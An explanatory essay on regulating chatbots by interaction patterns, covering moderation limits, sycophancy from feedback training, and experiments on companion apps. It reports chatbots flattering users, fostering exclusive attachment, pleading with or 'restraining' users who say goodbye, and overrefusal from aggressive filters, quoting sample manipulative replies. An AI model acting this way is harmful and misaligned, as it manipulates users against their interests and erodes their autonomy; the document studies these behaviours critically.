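# Regulating Conversational AI by Interaction Patterns Rather Than Individual Outputs

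## Single messages, design features and whole histories as targets of rules

Conversational AI is software that converses in ordinary language. Its most common form is the chatbot, a program built on a large language model, which is a statistical system that has learned from vast amounts of text which words are likely to follow others. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to survey figures in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. American states considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July.

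Much of the safety checking for chatbots looks at one message at a time. The alternative is to regulate interaction patterns, which are regularities in a chatbot's behaviour that appear only across several messages or sessions (a session is one continuous conversation). Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, write that the harms of companion chatbots "rarely arise from isolated utterances". Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, reached a similar view after a workshop with 13 regulators, researchers and civil-society specialists. Both are expert judgements rather than measurements, but the way chatbots work helps explain them.

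### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model keeps nothing between messages. ByteByteGo, an engineering newsletter, explains that the application rebuilds the conversation and sends it to the model at every turn. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each message and each reply takes about 100, the model processes about 1,100 tokens on the first turn and 1,300 on the second.

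The model's input begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions written by the application's developer. Bhayani's *Structure of Every LLM Chat* says it can set a persona, rules of behaviour and background facts about the user. The conversation so far comes next. When it grows too long, the application has to prune it, and Google's *Manage application history* mentions keeping only the latest turns or a shortened summary. A product with persistent memory, which uses information from earlier sessions in later ones, also adds stored notes about the user. The model generates a reply from this input by predicting likely text, and even the model's developers cannot know beforehand exactly what the reply will be.

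When a chatbot brings up something the user confided last week, the operator's software has retrieved that information and given it to the model. The operator is the business that makes the chatbot available, whether or not it built the model. The continuity that a user experiences as a relationship depends on the operator's records, as does most of the evidence of an interaction pattern.

### Why replies lean towards agreement

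After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it in a stage called post-training. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes its own answers, which developers score using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model showed sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company thought the clicks had probably amplified the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

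Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward score to people's choices between pairs of replies and then trains the chatbot to earn a high score. In the idealised case, the chance that the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to

p(*y* | *x*) × e^(β·r(*x*, *y*))

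where p is the chance before this training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a user states something false, and the model is equally likely to agree or to correct the error. If agreeing earns one point more, then at β = 1 the share of agreeing replies rises from 50% to 73%, and at β = 2 to 88%. If correcting earns more, the same pressure pushes the other way.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting replies did on the rest. Raters may well reward warmth and pleas to stay in the same way, but the experiment tested only factual errors.

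This procedure rewards each reply separately, given the conversation before it. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how users' interactions "evolve over time". Training can miss a slow build-up for much the same reason that a message filter can.

### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

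A companion chatbot is one that can meet social or emotional needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions. Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai are built for this. Fraser and colleagues list the usual features: a stable personality, expressions of affection, memory of personal details, and often avatars and unprompted messages. Negreiro and Anaç note in a 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, that users can also shape the character. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is an assistant offered for many tasks.

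People do not always use AI products according to these labels. In a 2025 survey of British teenagers that JCOTS cites, 79% had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the most popular, at 78%. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a product marketed for companionship. A six-month interview study described "relational drift", in which a user comes for help with a task and the exchanges gradually become intimate.

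Psychologists have an explanation that does not depend on the product. Fraser and colleagues report that language, back-and-forth exchange and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger social responses in people. Users can respond with real feeling even when they know they are talking to software. Loneliness may contribute, but people can become intensely attached without being lonely.

JCOTS concludes that the distinction between general-purpose and companion chatbots has no real use for policy, which goes a little further than its own evidence supports. In a test with simulated adolescent health emergencies, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. The label is a fair guide to the quality of a product's safeguards, though it doesn't predict well which users will become attached.

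### How output moderation works

Output moderation is a common way to enforce rules about what a chatbot may write. A separate model, called a classifier, scores each message for several categories of harm. If any score exceeds a threshold, the operator's software blocks the message or sends it for review; otherwise the user sees it.

The moderation service that OpenAI offers developers returns an overall flag and a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, and the operator decides how to act on them. Google's *Safety settings* uses four probability bands, from negligible to high, and the developer chooses the band at which blocking starts. The bands measure how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so in Google's example "The robot punched me" may rate higher than "The robot slashed me up". These adjustable filters are off by default in Google's recent models,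 but fixed protections, such as those against content that endangers children, always apply.

OpenAI's moderation categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Google's adjustable categories are similar. Neither list includes attachment, flattery or pressure to stay in the conversation.

Filters of this kind also do badly when the harm lies in the context. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) tested several on dialogues in which the reply is unsafe mainly because of the message it answers. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a harmful dialogue above a safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. HateBERT, a detector of abusive language, scored 0.51 and Meta's Llama Guard scored 0.59. The method they propose, which tracks the emotional drift of the model's word probabilities, scored 0.67, so it still ranks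 about one pair in three wrongly. They acknowledge that it may also mistake a comforting sentence for a harmful one, because both contain words of distress.

Some operators already take earlier conversations into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, they improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The technique shows that an operator can watch for a pattern across sessions, though here the pattern is in the user's behaviour rather than the chatbot's.

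### A week of messages that all pass

Suppose a user talks to a companion app most evenings. The app's operator has added a classifier for emotional pressure, with a threshold of 0.80, in addition to those for the standard categories. The messages and scores below are invented.

| Day | Chatbot's message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "You told me Sundays feel lonely. How was yesterday?" | 0.08 |
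| Tuesday | "There you are. I missed you." | 0.35 |
| Thursday | "Your sister means well, but she doesn't understand you like I do." | 0.55 |
| Friday, after the user says goodnight | "Already? Stay a bit longer, I was enjoying this." | 0.60 |
| Sunday, as a phone notification | "It's Sunday evening. I'm here if it gets too quiet." | 0.15 |

All five messages pass, but they look different when read in order. On Monday the app shows that it remembers what the user confided about loneliness, and on Tuesday it claims to have a feeling, which the user may feel obliged to respond to. Thursday's message is an exclusivity cue, a suggestion that the chatbot understands or cares for the user in a way other people do not. It is aimed at a relative who might have kept the user company on a Sunday. Friday's and Sunday's messages are re-engagement prompts, meant to keep a user from leaving or to bring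 the user back. The notification has one of the lowest scores of the week, but it arrives at the hour the user had described as lonely. Its effect depends on a conversation that the classifier is not given.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for several of these behaviours, including "attachment reinforcement", in which the chatbot presents the user's continued engagement as meeting its own needs. They ran the detectors on 705 conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion. When a reply contained attachment reinforcement, the next reply was about seven times as likely to contain it as replies in general. Such messages therefore come in runs, at least among users whose conversations had already gone wrong. Akpinar and colleagues add that a run describes the chatbot's behaviour and does not prove that anyone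 was harmed.

Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would block Thursday's and Friday's messages, but it would also block many warm, harmless ones. Over-blocking matters most where people talk about their feelings. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation systems over real therapy sessions because they were concerned that filters may keep chatbots from discussing subjects that therapy has to cover.

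Adding up the scores does not work either, because the total mostly reflects how much a person chats. If each score were an independent probability that the message is improper, the chance of at least one improper message in the week would be 91%. But by the same calculation, the chance would be 87% for a user who received 100 bland messages scoring 0.02 each.

A conditional rate, such as how often a chatbot objects when users try to leave, is more informative, especially when compared with the rates of other chatbots. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) takes this approach. It treats a companion chatbot's behaviour as a policy, meaning a systematic way of responding to what users do, which researchers can compare across platforms and follow over weeks. Agreement between the study's annotators ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people can label such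 behaviour with fair consistency. The invented week contains only one goodbye, which is too few to compute a rate, so proving a pattern would take more weeks or more users.

### Four kinds of rule

Fraser and colleagues group current measures by purpose into "locks and blocks" (age gates and content filters), measures against unhealthy relationships, and accountability measures. For enforcement, it helps to group rules by what someone must examine to decide whether an operator has broken them.

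An **output rule** is a rule that a person can apply by reading one chatbot message alone. Examples are "a chatbot must not claim to be human" and "a chatbot must not ask a user to stay for its own sake", which Friday's message would breach. Output rules can therefore cover emotional pressure if they are drafted precisely enough. They cannot sensibly cover Monday's question or Sunday's notification, because no reasonable rule would ban either sentence. Chat between people raises the same difficulty. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages from the gaming platform into 50-line conversations before labelling them, because the same line can be innocent or part of grooming.

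A **feature rule** forbids or requires a design feature, such as memory, push notifications or time limits. An inspector can check compliance by examining the app and its settings, without reading anyone's conversations. A ban on notifications would have prevented Sunday's message. A ban on memory would have prevented Monday's, but it would also have stopped the app from remembering useful details such as a food allergy or a child's name. Neither ban would have prevented the other three messages. JCOTS recommends that legislators "target design features rather than content", but its list of features includes both login streaks, which anyone who opens the app can see, and sycophancy, which is a tendency of the model. To show that a model is sycophantic, someone has to collect its replies and count how many are sycophantic. A law against sycophantic design would therefore require the same kind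 of proof as a pattern rule, even if it were written as a feature rule.

Under a **pattern rule**, the breach depends on a history of interaction. An example is "an operator must not let its chatbot repeatedly meet attempts to leave with emotional appeals". The enforcer needs the messages in order and with their times, the notifications, and a way to tell whether the sessions belong to one person. The rule must also fix how many instances count, over what period and against what baseline. Laws often don't define the limits of a session, so even counting instances is uncertain. This is the only kind of rule that describes what happened in the invented week, and it requires the most intimate records. Akpinar and colleagues reduce the intrusion by scoring only the chatbot's side of the conversation, but this leaves out the user's attempts to leave.

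A **process duty** requires the operator to assess, reduce, document or audit a risk, regardless of what any one message contains. The risk might be emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot for emotional support to a degree that harms the user or displaces other relationships. The regulator reads risk assessments, test results and records of what the company changed, and may never see a conversation. The duty's effectiveness therefore depends on what the company tests. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, expert reviews and a trial with a small group of users. The numbers looked good, though some of the experts felt that the model was slightly off, and none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. A duty simply to test before release would not have prevented that launch. Pi and colleagues see a related weakness in assessments at fixed intervals,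 which suit a product that stays the same better than one that adapts to each user between inspections.

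## The argument for judging patterns, and the objections to it

The case for looking beyond single messages rests on a short argument:

1. Some harms arise only when chatbot messages accumulate, although no message among them is harmful alone.
2. An output rule cannot detect accumulation, because it applies to one message at a time.
3. Output rules alone therefore leave those harms unregulated.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not establish that a pattern rule should fill the gap. A limit on memory or a duty to assess risks might fill it instead. The first premise is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is uneven.

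### Do harms accumulate?

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and contains nothing prohibited. Over several sessions, however, the assistant keeps confirming the same account and adapts to the explanations the person accepts, which makes other explanations harder to consider.

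Judging a pattern takes more than counting small faults, because one message can change the effect of another. Li and colleagues point out that repetition can make a claim seem more credible, and that a request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts the chatbot. Order matters too, because a later reply can correct an earlier one. They compare this to social media, where every post in a feed may be permissible while the feed as a whole keeps a user's view narrow. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for the mistake of concluding that a product is safe for long use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable.

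Li and colleagues present the distrustful user as an illustration, not as evidence that such cases are common. They add that repetition also helps people learn and feel supported, so anyone who alleges harm has to name a bad outcome and connect it to the chatbot.

There is better evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can drift. *When Chatbots Accommodate* analysed weekly conversations over four weeks between 110 people and a GPT-4.1 chatbot with persistent memory. The chatbot gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. A single reply without a question is not a fault, so the change is visible only across the series. It is unknown whether the change hurt anyone. In some kinds of distress, the chatbot also became more likely to set boundaries or refer people to outside help, which a safety team might welcome.

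The patterns are better documented than their harm to people. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, finds little support for a general causal link between design features and emotional harm, though correlational evidence is growing. Fraser and colleagues treat the known suicides and psychotic episodes as "sentinel events", cases that reveal a plausible mechanism without proving a general cause. A person who grows more isolated while using a chatbot may be withdrawing because of it, or may have turned to it because they were already isolated. The first premise is therefore plausible but not established.

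If the premise is true, existing law has particular difficulty with such harms. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that the law copes well with "one-shot" harms, which cross a defined threshold and have a traceable cause. It also tends to protect groups whose vulnerability legislators can identify beforehand, such as children. An adult who becomes vulnerable through the relationship with a chatbot did not belong to any protected group when signing up.

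### Could a stricter output rule do the job?

The second premise is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to look at an interaction history. If a harmful pattern consists of recognisable messages, a rule that blocks each of them would stop the pattern.

Some of these messages are easy to recognise. Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025) describes a test in which researchers from Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for children, told an AI companion that their friends thought they talked to it too much. It replied that the friends "might not understand our connection" and asked the user not to let other people's opinions decide how much they talked. A rule against exclusivity cues would cover that reply even if it were judged without the rest of the conversation.

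Akpinar and colleagues, whose detectors found runs of attachment reinforcement, chose their eight target behaviours partly because each can be measured in a single reply. The eight include attachment reinforcement, presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships, and promising to agree whatever the evidence. In their best detector, a lightweight classifier picks out suspicious replies and a language model then checks them. On average across the eight behaviours, 86% of the replies it flagged showed the behaviour (its precision), and it flagged 76% of all the replies that showed the behaviour (its recall).

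Those figures come from a test set with far more offending replies than ordinary conversation contains, so an operator that blocks whatever the detector flags could block more harmless replies than offending ones. If one reply in five in the test showed the behaviour, a precision of 86% means that the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless replies. If only one reply in a hundred shows the behaviour in ordinary use, then out of 10,000 replies the detector would catch 76 of the 100 offending ones and wrongly flag about 300 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about four harmless replies for every offending one. The one-in-five and one-in-a-hundred rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever the behaviour is rare.

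Akpinar and colleagues warn that outright suppression can conceal such errors and drive users to less restrictive products. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) similarly warns that aggressive intervention can make a chatbot refuse too much. To avoid this, it proposes a separate monitor that advises the chatbot how to answer next. The monitor acts on one reply at a time, but it bases its advice on the conversation so far.

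A stricter output rule would still miss replies that are acceptable in themselves, such as the assistant's sympathy in the example of the distrustful user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversations between AI companions and simulated users with different personalities. Empathetic replies sometimes reinforced a user's wish to restrict food, and audits that test one prompt at a time may miss this. Narrow output rules can therefore remove the most obvious emotional pressure, but not kind replies that gradually push a user in a harmful direction.

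### Locks, blocks, relationships and accountability

Fraser and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by comparing Australia's online safety code, the companion chatbot laws of New York and California, and OpenAI's safety policies.

Fraser and colleagues want to keep both locks (age gates) and blocks (content filters), and they regard children as the clearest case for them. But they object that vulnerability also depends on a person's circumstances. Isolation or poor mental health can put an adult at risk, and age gates don't screen for either.

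Relational measures address the relationship between user and chatbot. The simplest is a notice that the chatbot is not human. This is easy to add and may help some people, but *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that participants in research by Data & Society, an American research institute, already knew this and found comfort in the chatbot anyway. OpenAI has gone further, with systems that move severely distressed users to a less emotive model and alert parents when a child is in acute distress. It has also proposed contacting emergency services when parents cannot intervene. These steps move the user out of the harmful exchange and towards someone or something safer. OpenAI concedes that the difficulty is detecting distress reliably.

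The third group concerns accountability. New York and California let injured people sue. Australia requires complaint procedures, annual reports and dedicated safety staff, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues compare the problem to pollution, because the company earns money from long engagement while the resulting harm falls on users, families and public services. They think voluntary company policies cannot correct that incentive, but acknowledge that formal procedures can become box-ticking.

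None of the regimes they examine combines all three groups well. Australia has strong locks, blocks and accountability but few relational measures, while OpenAI has the most developed relational measures but no outside enforcement. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* divides current rules somewhat differently, into safety guardrails, restrictions on manipulative features, and a duty of loyalty that would forbid fostering emotional dependence.

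Fraser and colleagues would go beyond a combination of the three. They propose an open-ended duty of care, under which a provider must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and must act in users' best interests. They base this duty on the provider's power over users, because a company that controls a companion can alter the relationship and profits from the user's reliance. In employment, consumer and other areas of law, those who benefit from the reliance of weaker parties owe them duties. A duty of care could cover an interaction pattern that no legislator had foreseen. It would also be stricter than a process duty, because completing a checklist would not prove compliance.

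Providers would resist a duty whose limits they could not know in advance. Fraser and colleagues recount that Britain began with a broad duty for online platforms and ended with fairly specific rules that protect a company from liability if it follows them. They suggest that courts could limit the new duty with familiar concepts, such as reasonableness, and that regulators and industry could write guidance together. They leave a full theory of the duty to later work. That theory will be hard to develop because "best interests" requires a view of when an artificial relationship is good for someone, which people disagree about.

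### From discrete harms to cumulative social effects

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that when a request for practical help drifts into emotional support, a good experience makes the user more likely to confide in an AI next time and less likely to confide in a friend. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. They cite a 28-day experiment in which people who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for talking about personal issues.

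They ask legislators to replace a "product-safety model" of discrete harms with one that addresses the social consequences of routine use. The rules should clearly cover general-purpose chatbots. Operators would have to warn new users that the product may change where they seek support, and tell them when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. Operators would also have to separate such conversations from engagement metrics such as time spent and return visits, and prompt users to share their worries with a friend, relative or professional. Regulators would cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations. Large platforms would publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness or less human contact.

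Hardly any of these measures are pattern rules. The memory cap is a feature rule, the audits are a process duty, and an inspector could check the use of engagement metrics in the company's records. Only the notice about a change of subject requires following the conversation, which the operator's software would do. The audits could also find harms that don't appear in any one person's history. For example, if millions of people each confide slightly less in their friends, each chat log may still look healthy.

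The notices are the weakest part of the plan. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that most users ignore warning labels. The experiment also gives limited grounds for alarm, because people who try a helpful service often come to prefer it, and the participants' reported preferences may differ from what they do. To show harm, researchers would need to find that human relationships suffered.

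### When attachment becomes dependence

There is no agreed point at which attachment becomes dependence. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the word "dependency" is controversial here, because psychologists do not usually apply it to comparable relationships between people. Ambrose rejects "addiction" as a scientific description of chatbot use. Teo and colleagues, who take the risks more seriously, still conclude that there is no theory of harm for companion AI that would explain what is harmful, for whom and in which circumstances.

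This objection is serious for a law that forbids an operator to cause dependence, because a court would have to diagnose the user. It has less force against a law about conduct, such as a rule that a chatbot must not repeatedly answer goodbyes with emotional appeals, which can apply whether or not anyone became dependent. Legislators still need a reason to prohibit that conduct, but interference with a person's decision to leave is a reason in itself.

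### Help for lonely users and the choices of adults

The warmth that may create dependence also helps people. Teo and colleagues note that most documented interactions with companions have been harmless, and that some users have felt less lonely or credited a chatbot with preventing a suicide. They expect both benefits and harms to grow as a chatbot becomes more human-like, so a rule that made companions colder would probably reduce both. Ambrose adds that chatbots are available at any hour, in a country where shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million people. Sudden changes can also hurt users. Some felt they had lost someone when Replika and OpenAI toned down the emotional behaviour of their products.

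A careful rule can limit some of the pressure a companion puts on users without making it less warm. A companion that says a friendly goodbye is no less warm than one that pleads with the user to stay. Writing such a rule is harder for the distrustful user, because the same reply may both comfort and harm them. In that case, a regulator would need evidence about what happens to users before it could reasonably demand a change.

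Adults may also want such a relationship knowing fully what it is. Teo and colleagues describe companion use as a possible exercise of autonomy, through which people seek connection and develop their identities. Ambrose argues that legislators should leave flattery alone, citing a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. That finding supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because people's preferences are a poor measure of their interests if they prefer bad advice when it flatters them.

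Li and colleagues reply that a user's next request partly reflects the chatbot's previous answers, so repeated use does not prove an independent preference. Taken too far, though, that reasoning would discredit almost any taste that people acquire through experience. For adults, the better course is to protect their ability to leave, change the chatbot's manner and delete its memory, without regulating the relationship itself. This does not extend to children, for whom even Ambrose relies more on parental controls than on the child's own choice.

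### Vague rules

Ambrose's most practical objection is that such rules are hard to draft clearly. A general duty to prevent harm to minors would be hard to comply with and would invite lawsuits, and it also raises free-speech questions in the United States. Cautious operators might respond by restricting useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. "Sycophancy" is also unclear as a legal term, since one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another fawning.

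Numbers can make a rule more definite. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI may weaken people's own judgement, uses a scoring guide that counts one instance in every 10 to 15 messages as a sustained pattern. One instance in 20 or more generally does not count, unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are very high. The guide shows that a threshold is possible, although applying its exceptions still requires judgement. The numbers are meant for classifying conversations and do not mark the point at which harm begins.

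A clear threshold works only if the behaviour can be counted accurately. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the language model that labelled replies found only about a third of those that human annotators had classed as boundary-setting, pushback or referral. An enforcer who relied on it would wrongly accuse some chatbots of never challenging their users. With a fixed threshold, an operator also knows exactly how much pressure it may apply. An open-ended duty avoids that loophole but leaves operators less certain about what is allowed, so legislators cannot fully solve both problems with the same rule.

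### Private conversations

Enforcing a pattern rule may require monitoring private conversations. Ambrose opposes a federal bill that would collect logs of children's conversations, because young people ask chatbots about health or sexual orientation when they feel unable to ask at home. Oduro's proposals suggest a less intrusive approach, in which operators report aggregate figures and record the risks their systems detected and how they responded. A regulator can then examine rates without reading a teenager's messages, but the operator's software still has to analyse them. The privacy objection is therefore strongest against rules that would require operators to keep or disclose conversations they could otherwise delete.

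### Can competition do the work?

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, doubts that much of what chatbots produce needs direct regulation. Zhang argues that operators compete on the quality of their answers, which includes avoiding harmful ones, and that dissatisfied users can easily switch to a rival. People can also check a chatbot's answers against search engines, newspapers and other sources. Some users can be careless as long as enough others are careful to put pressure on the companies. In early 2024 Zhang counted more than ten products competing with ChatGPT, and argued that two or three strong competitors are sometimes enough.

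Zhang writes about harmful content, bias and misinformation, and concedes that markets can fail. The argument depends on users noticing when quality declines. They may well notice a false date, but flattery can feel like an improvement. Switching is also harder when the old companion has months of shared memories that the new one lacks. A friend or relative could offer an outside view, but exclusivity cues encourage users to discount what those people say.

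OpenAI's experience suggests that customer pressure can even lead companies to encourage attachment. Fraser and colleagues report that OpenAI reduced its chatbot's simulated emotion and attachment, then restored the intimate features after a backlash from users, though it also strengthened its safeguards. Competition could still help if customers had better information. Zhang favours well-designed transparency and audit requirements over outright prohibitions, and published figures on how often each companion chatbot objects when a user says goodbye would let people compare products before they become attached.

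### Where an output rule is better

Regulators should judge suicide instructions by the individual message, without waiting for a pattern, because a single message can contribute to a death, the danger is clear from its wording, and a mistaken refusal usually does far less harm than a missed case. One instance is also enough to justify intervention when a chatbot sends sexual content to a child or falsely claims to be a licensed therapist. Writers who disagree on most other questions support safeguards against suicide or self-harm. Ambrose supports protocols that refer suicidal users to crisis services, Oduro wants them alongside limits on dependence, and Fraser and colleagues defend blocks on content that encourages self-harm.

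The most suitable rule depends on where the harm becomes visible:

| Harm | Most suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for suicide | Output rule | One message is enough |
| Pleas not to leave | Narrow output rule, plus a pattern rule | An open plea is recognisable alone, but subtler pressure shows in how often it follows a goodbye |
| Steady confirmation of a user's suspicions | Pattern rule or process duty | Each reply may be acceptable |
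| Less confiding between people across a population | Process duty | Individual histories may look healthy |

In practice, each approach also depends on the other. Pattern rules need good definitions of single messages, because counting exclusivity cues over a month requires recognising each one. Output rules need testing over long conversations. Teo and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A chatbot that refuses to give suicide instructions in its first reply may still give them after hundreds of messages, and testing isolated prompts would not reveal this.

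## Experiments on how chatbot behaviour changes users

In the invented week, the companion answered a goodbye by asking the user to stay longer. Real companion apps do it too. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often they do this and ran experiments to see whether it keeps people talking.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

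Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and in 23.2% of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share exceeded 50% among the conversations with the most messages. A farewell is therefore a clear sign to the software that an engaged user is about to leave.

The researchers audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the app's reply, repeated this 200 times per app, and had two people classify the replies.

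PolyBuzz answered with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, while Flourish never did. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
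| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous topic | 3% |

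The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

These replies came after only four exchanges, in fresh conversations or from new accounts, so they did not depend on any earlier history with the user. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish whether the cause is training, the developers' instructions or something else. On three of the apps, they picked popular characters at random. Users write the characters on Character.AI, so some of the clinginess may be part of a role that a user invented, although the operator still chooses to offer that role.

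### Why people stay after saying goodbye

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that the researchers built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell. Jessie replied at random with a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, which covered every tactic except ignoring the goodbye. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

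After the polite goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. After the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics produced between 0.9 and 1.6 messages and kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase, but the multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone answered the polite goodbye. The most effective tactic gained about three messages and 80 seconds. The participants were also saying goodbye because the study told them to, and people who have their own reasons to leave might be harder to keep.

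Participants then rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained the reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed users sent a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings, and participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended.

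The transcripts show that people also stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, 43% answered politely and 15% objected. When Jessie pleaded not to be left alone again, one participant replied reassuringly, "You have been more than enough."

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after a 5-minute conversation and a 15-minute one. The tactic evidently does not depend on rapport built up during a conversation, so a rule about single replies could cover at least this form of pressure. The result may not hold for companions that people have used for months, and De Freitas and colleagues think that appeals to guilt may need a longer relationship to work.

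Manipulation can also drive an operator's customers away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. People who read either of the last two replies were also more willing to warn others about the app and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint about one more thing averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply, although people rated it as more manipulative.

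The tactic that held people longest therefore provoked no measurable backlash. This is a problem for Zhang's argument that competition will discipline chatbots, because customers may punish a companion that pretends to grab them by the arm but tolerate one that keeps hinting at a secret. Participants were reacting to an imagined app, however, and people who see the same hint every night may tire of it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate, so subtle hooks probably work so well because they hide that intent.

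### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Experiments that last 15 minutes cannot show whether users become dependent on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and also assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

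They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). The emotional dependence scale measures distress at separation from the chatbot and a perceived need for it. Participants' scores on this scale started low, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

The differences between the versions were small, and some were unexpected, since a more human-like chatbot did not necessarily make people more dependent. With time of use held constant, people who used the engaging voice ended 0.11 points lower on dependence than people who typed, and those who used the neutral voice ended 0.07 points lower. People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than people who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

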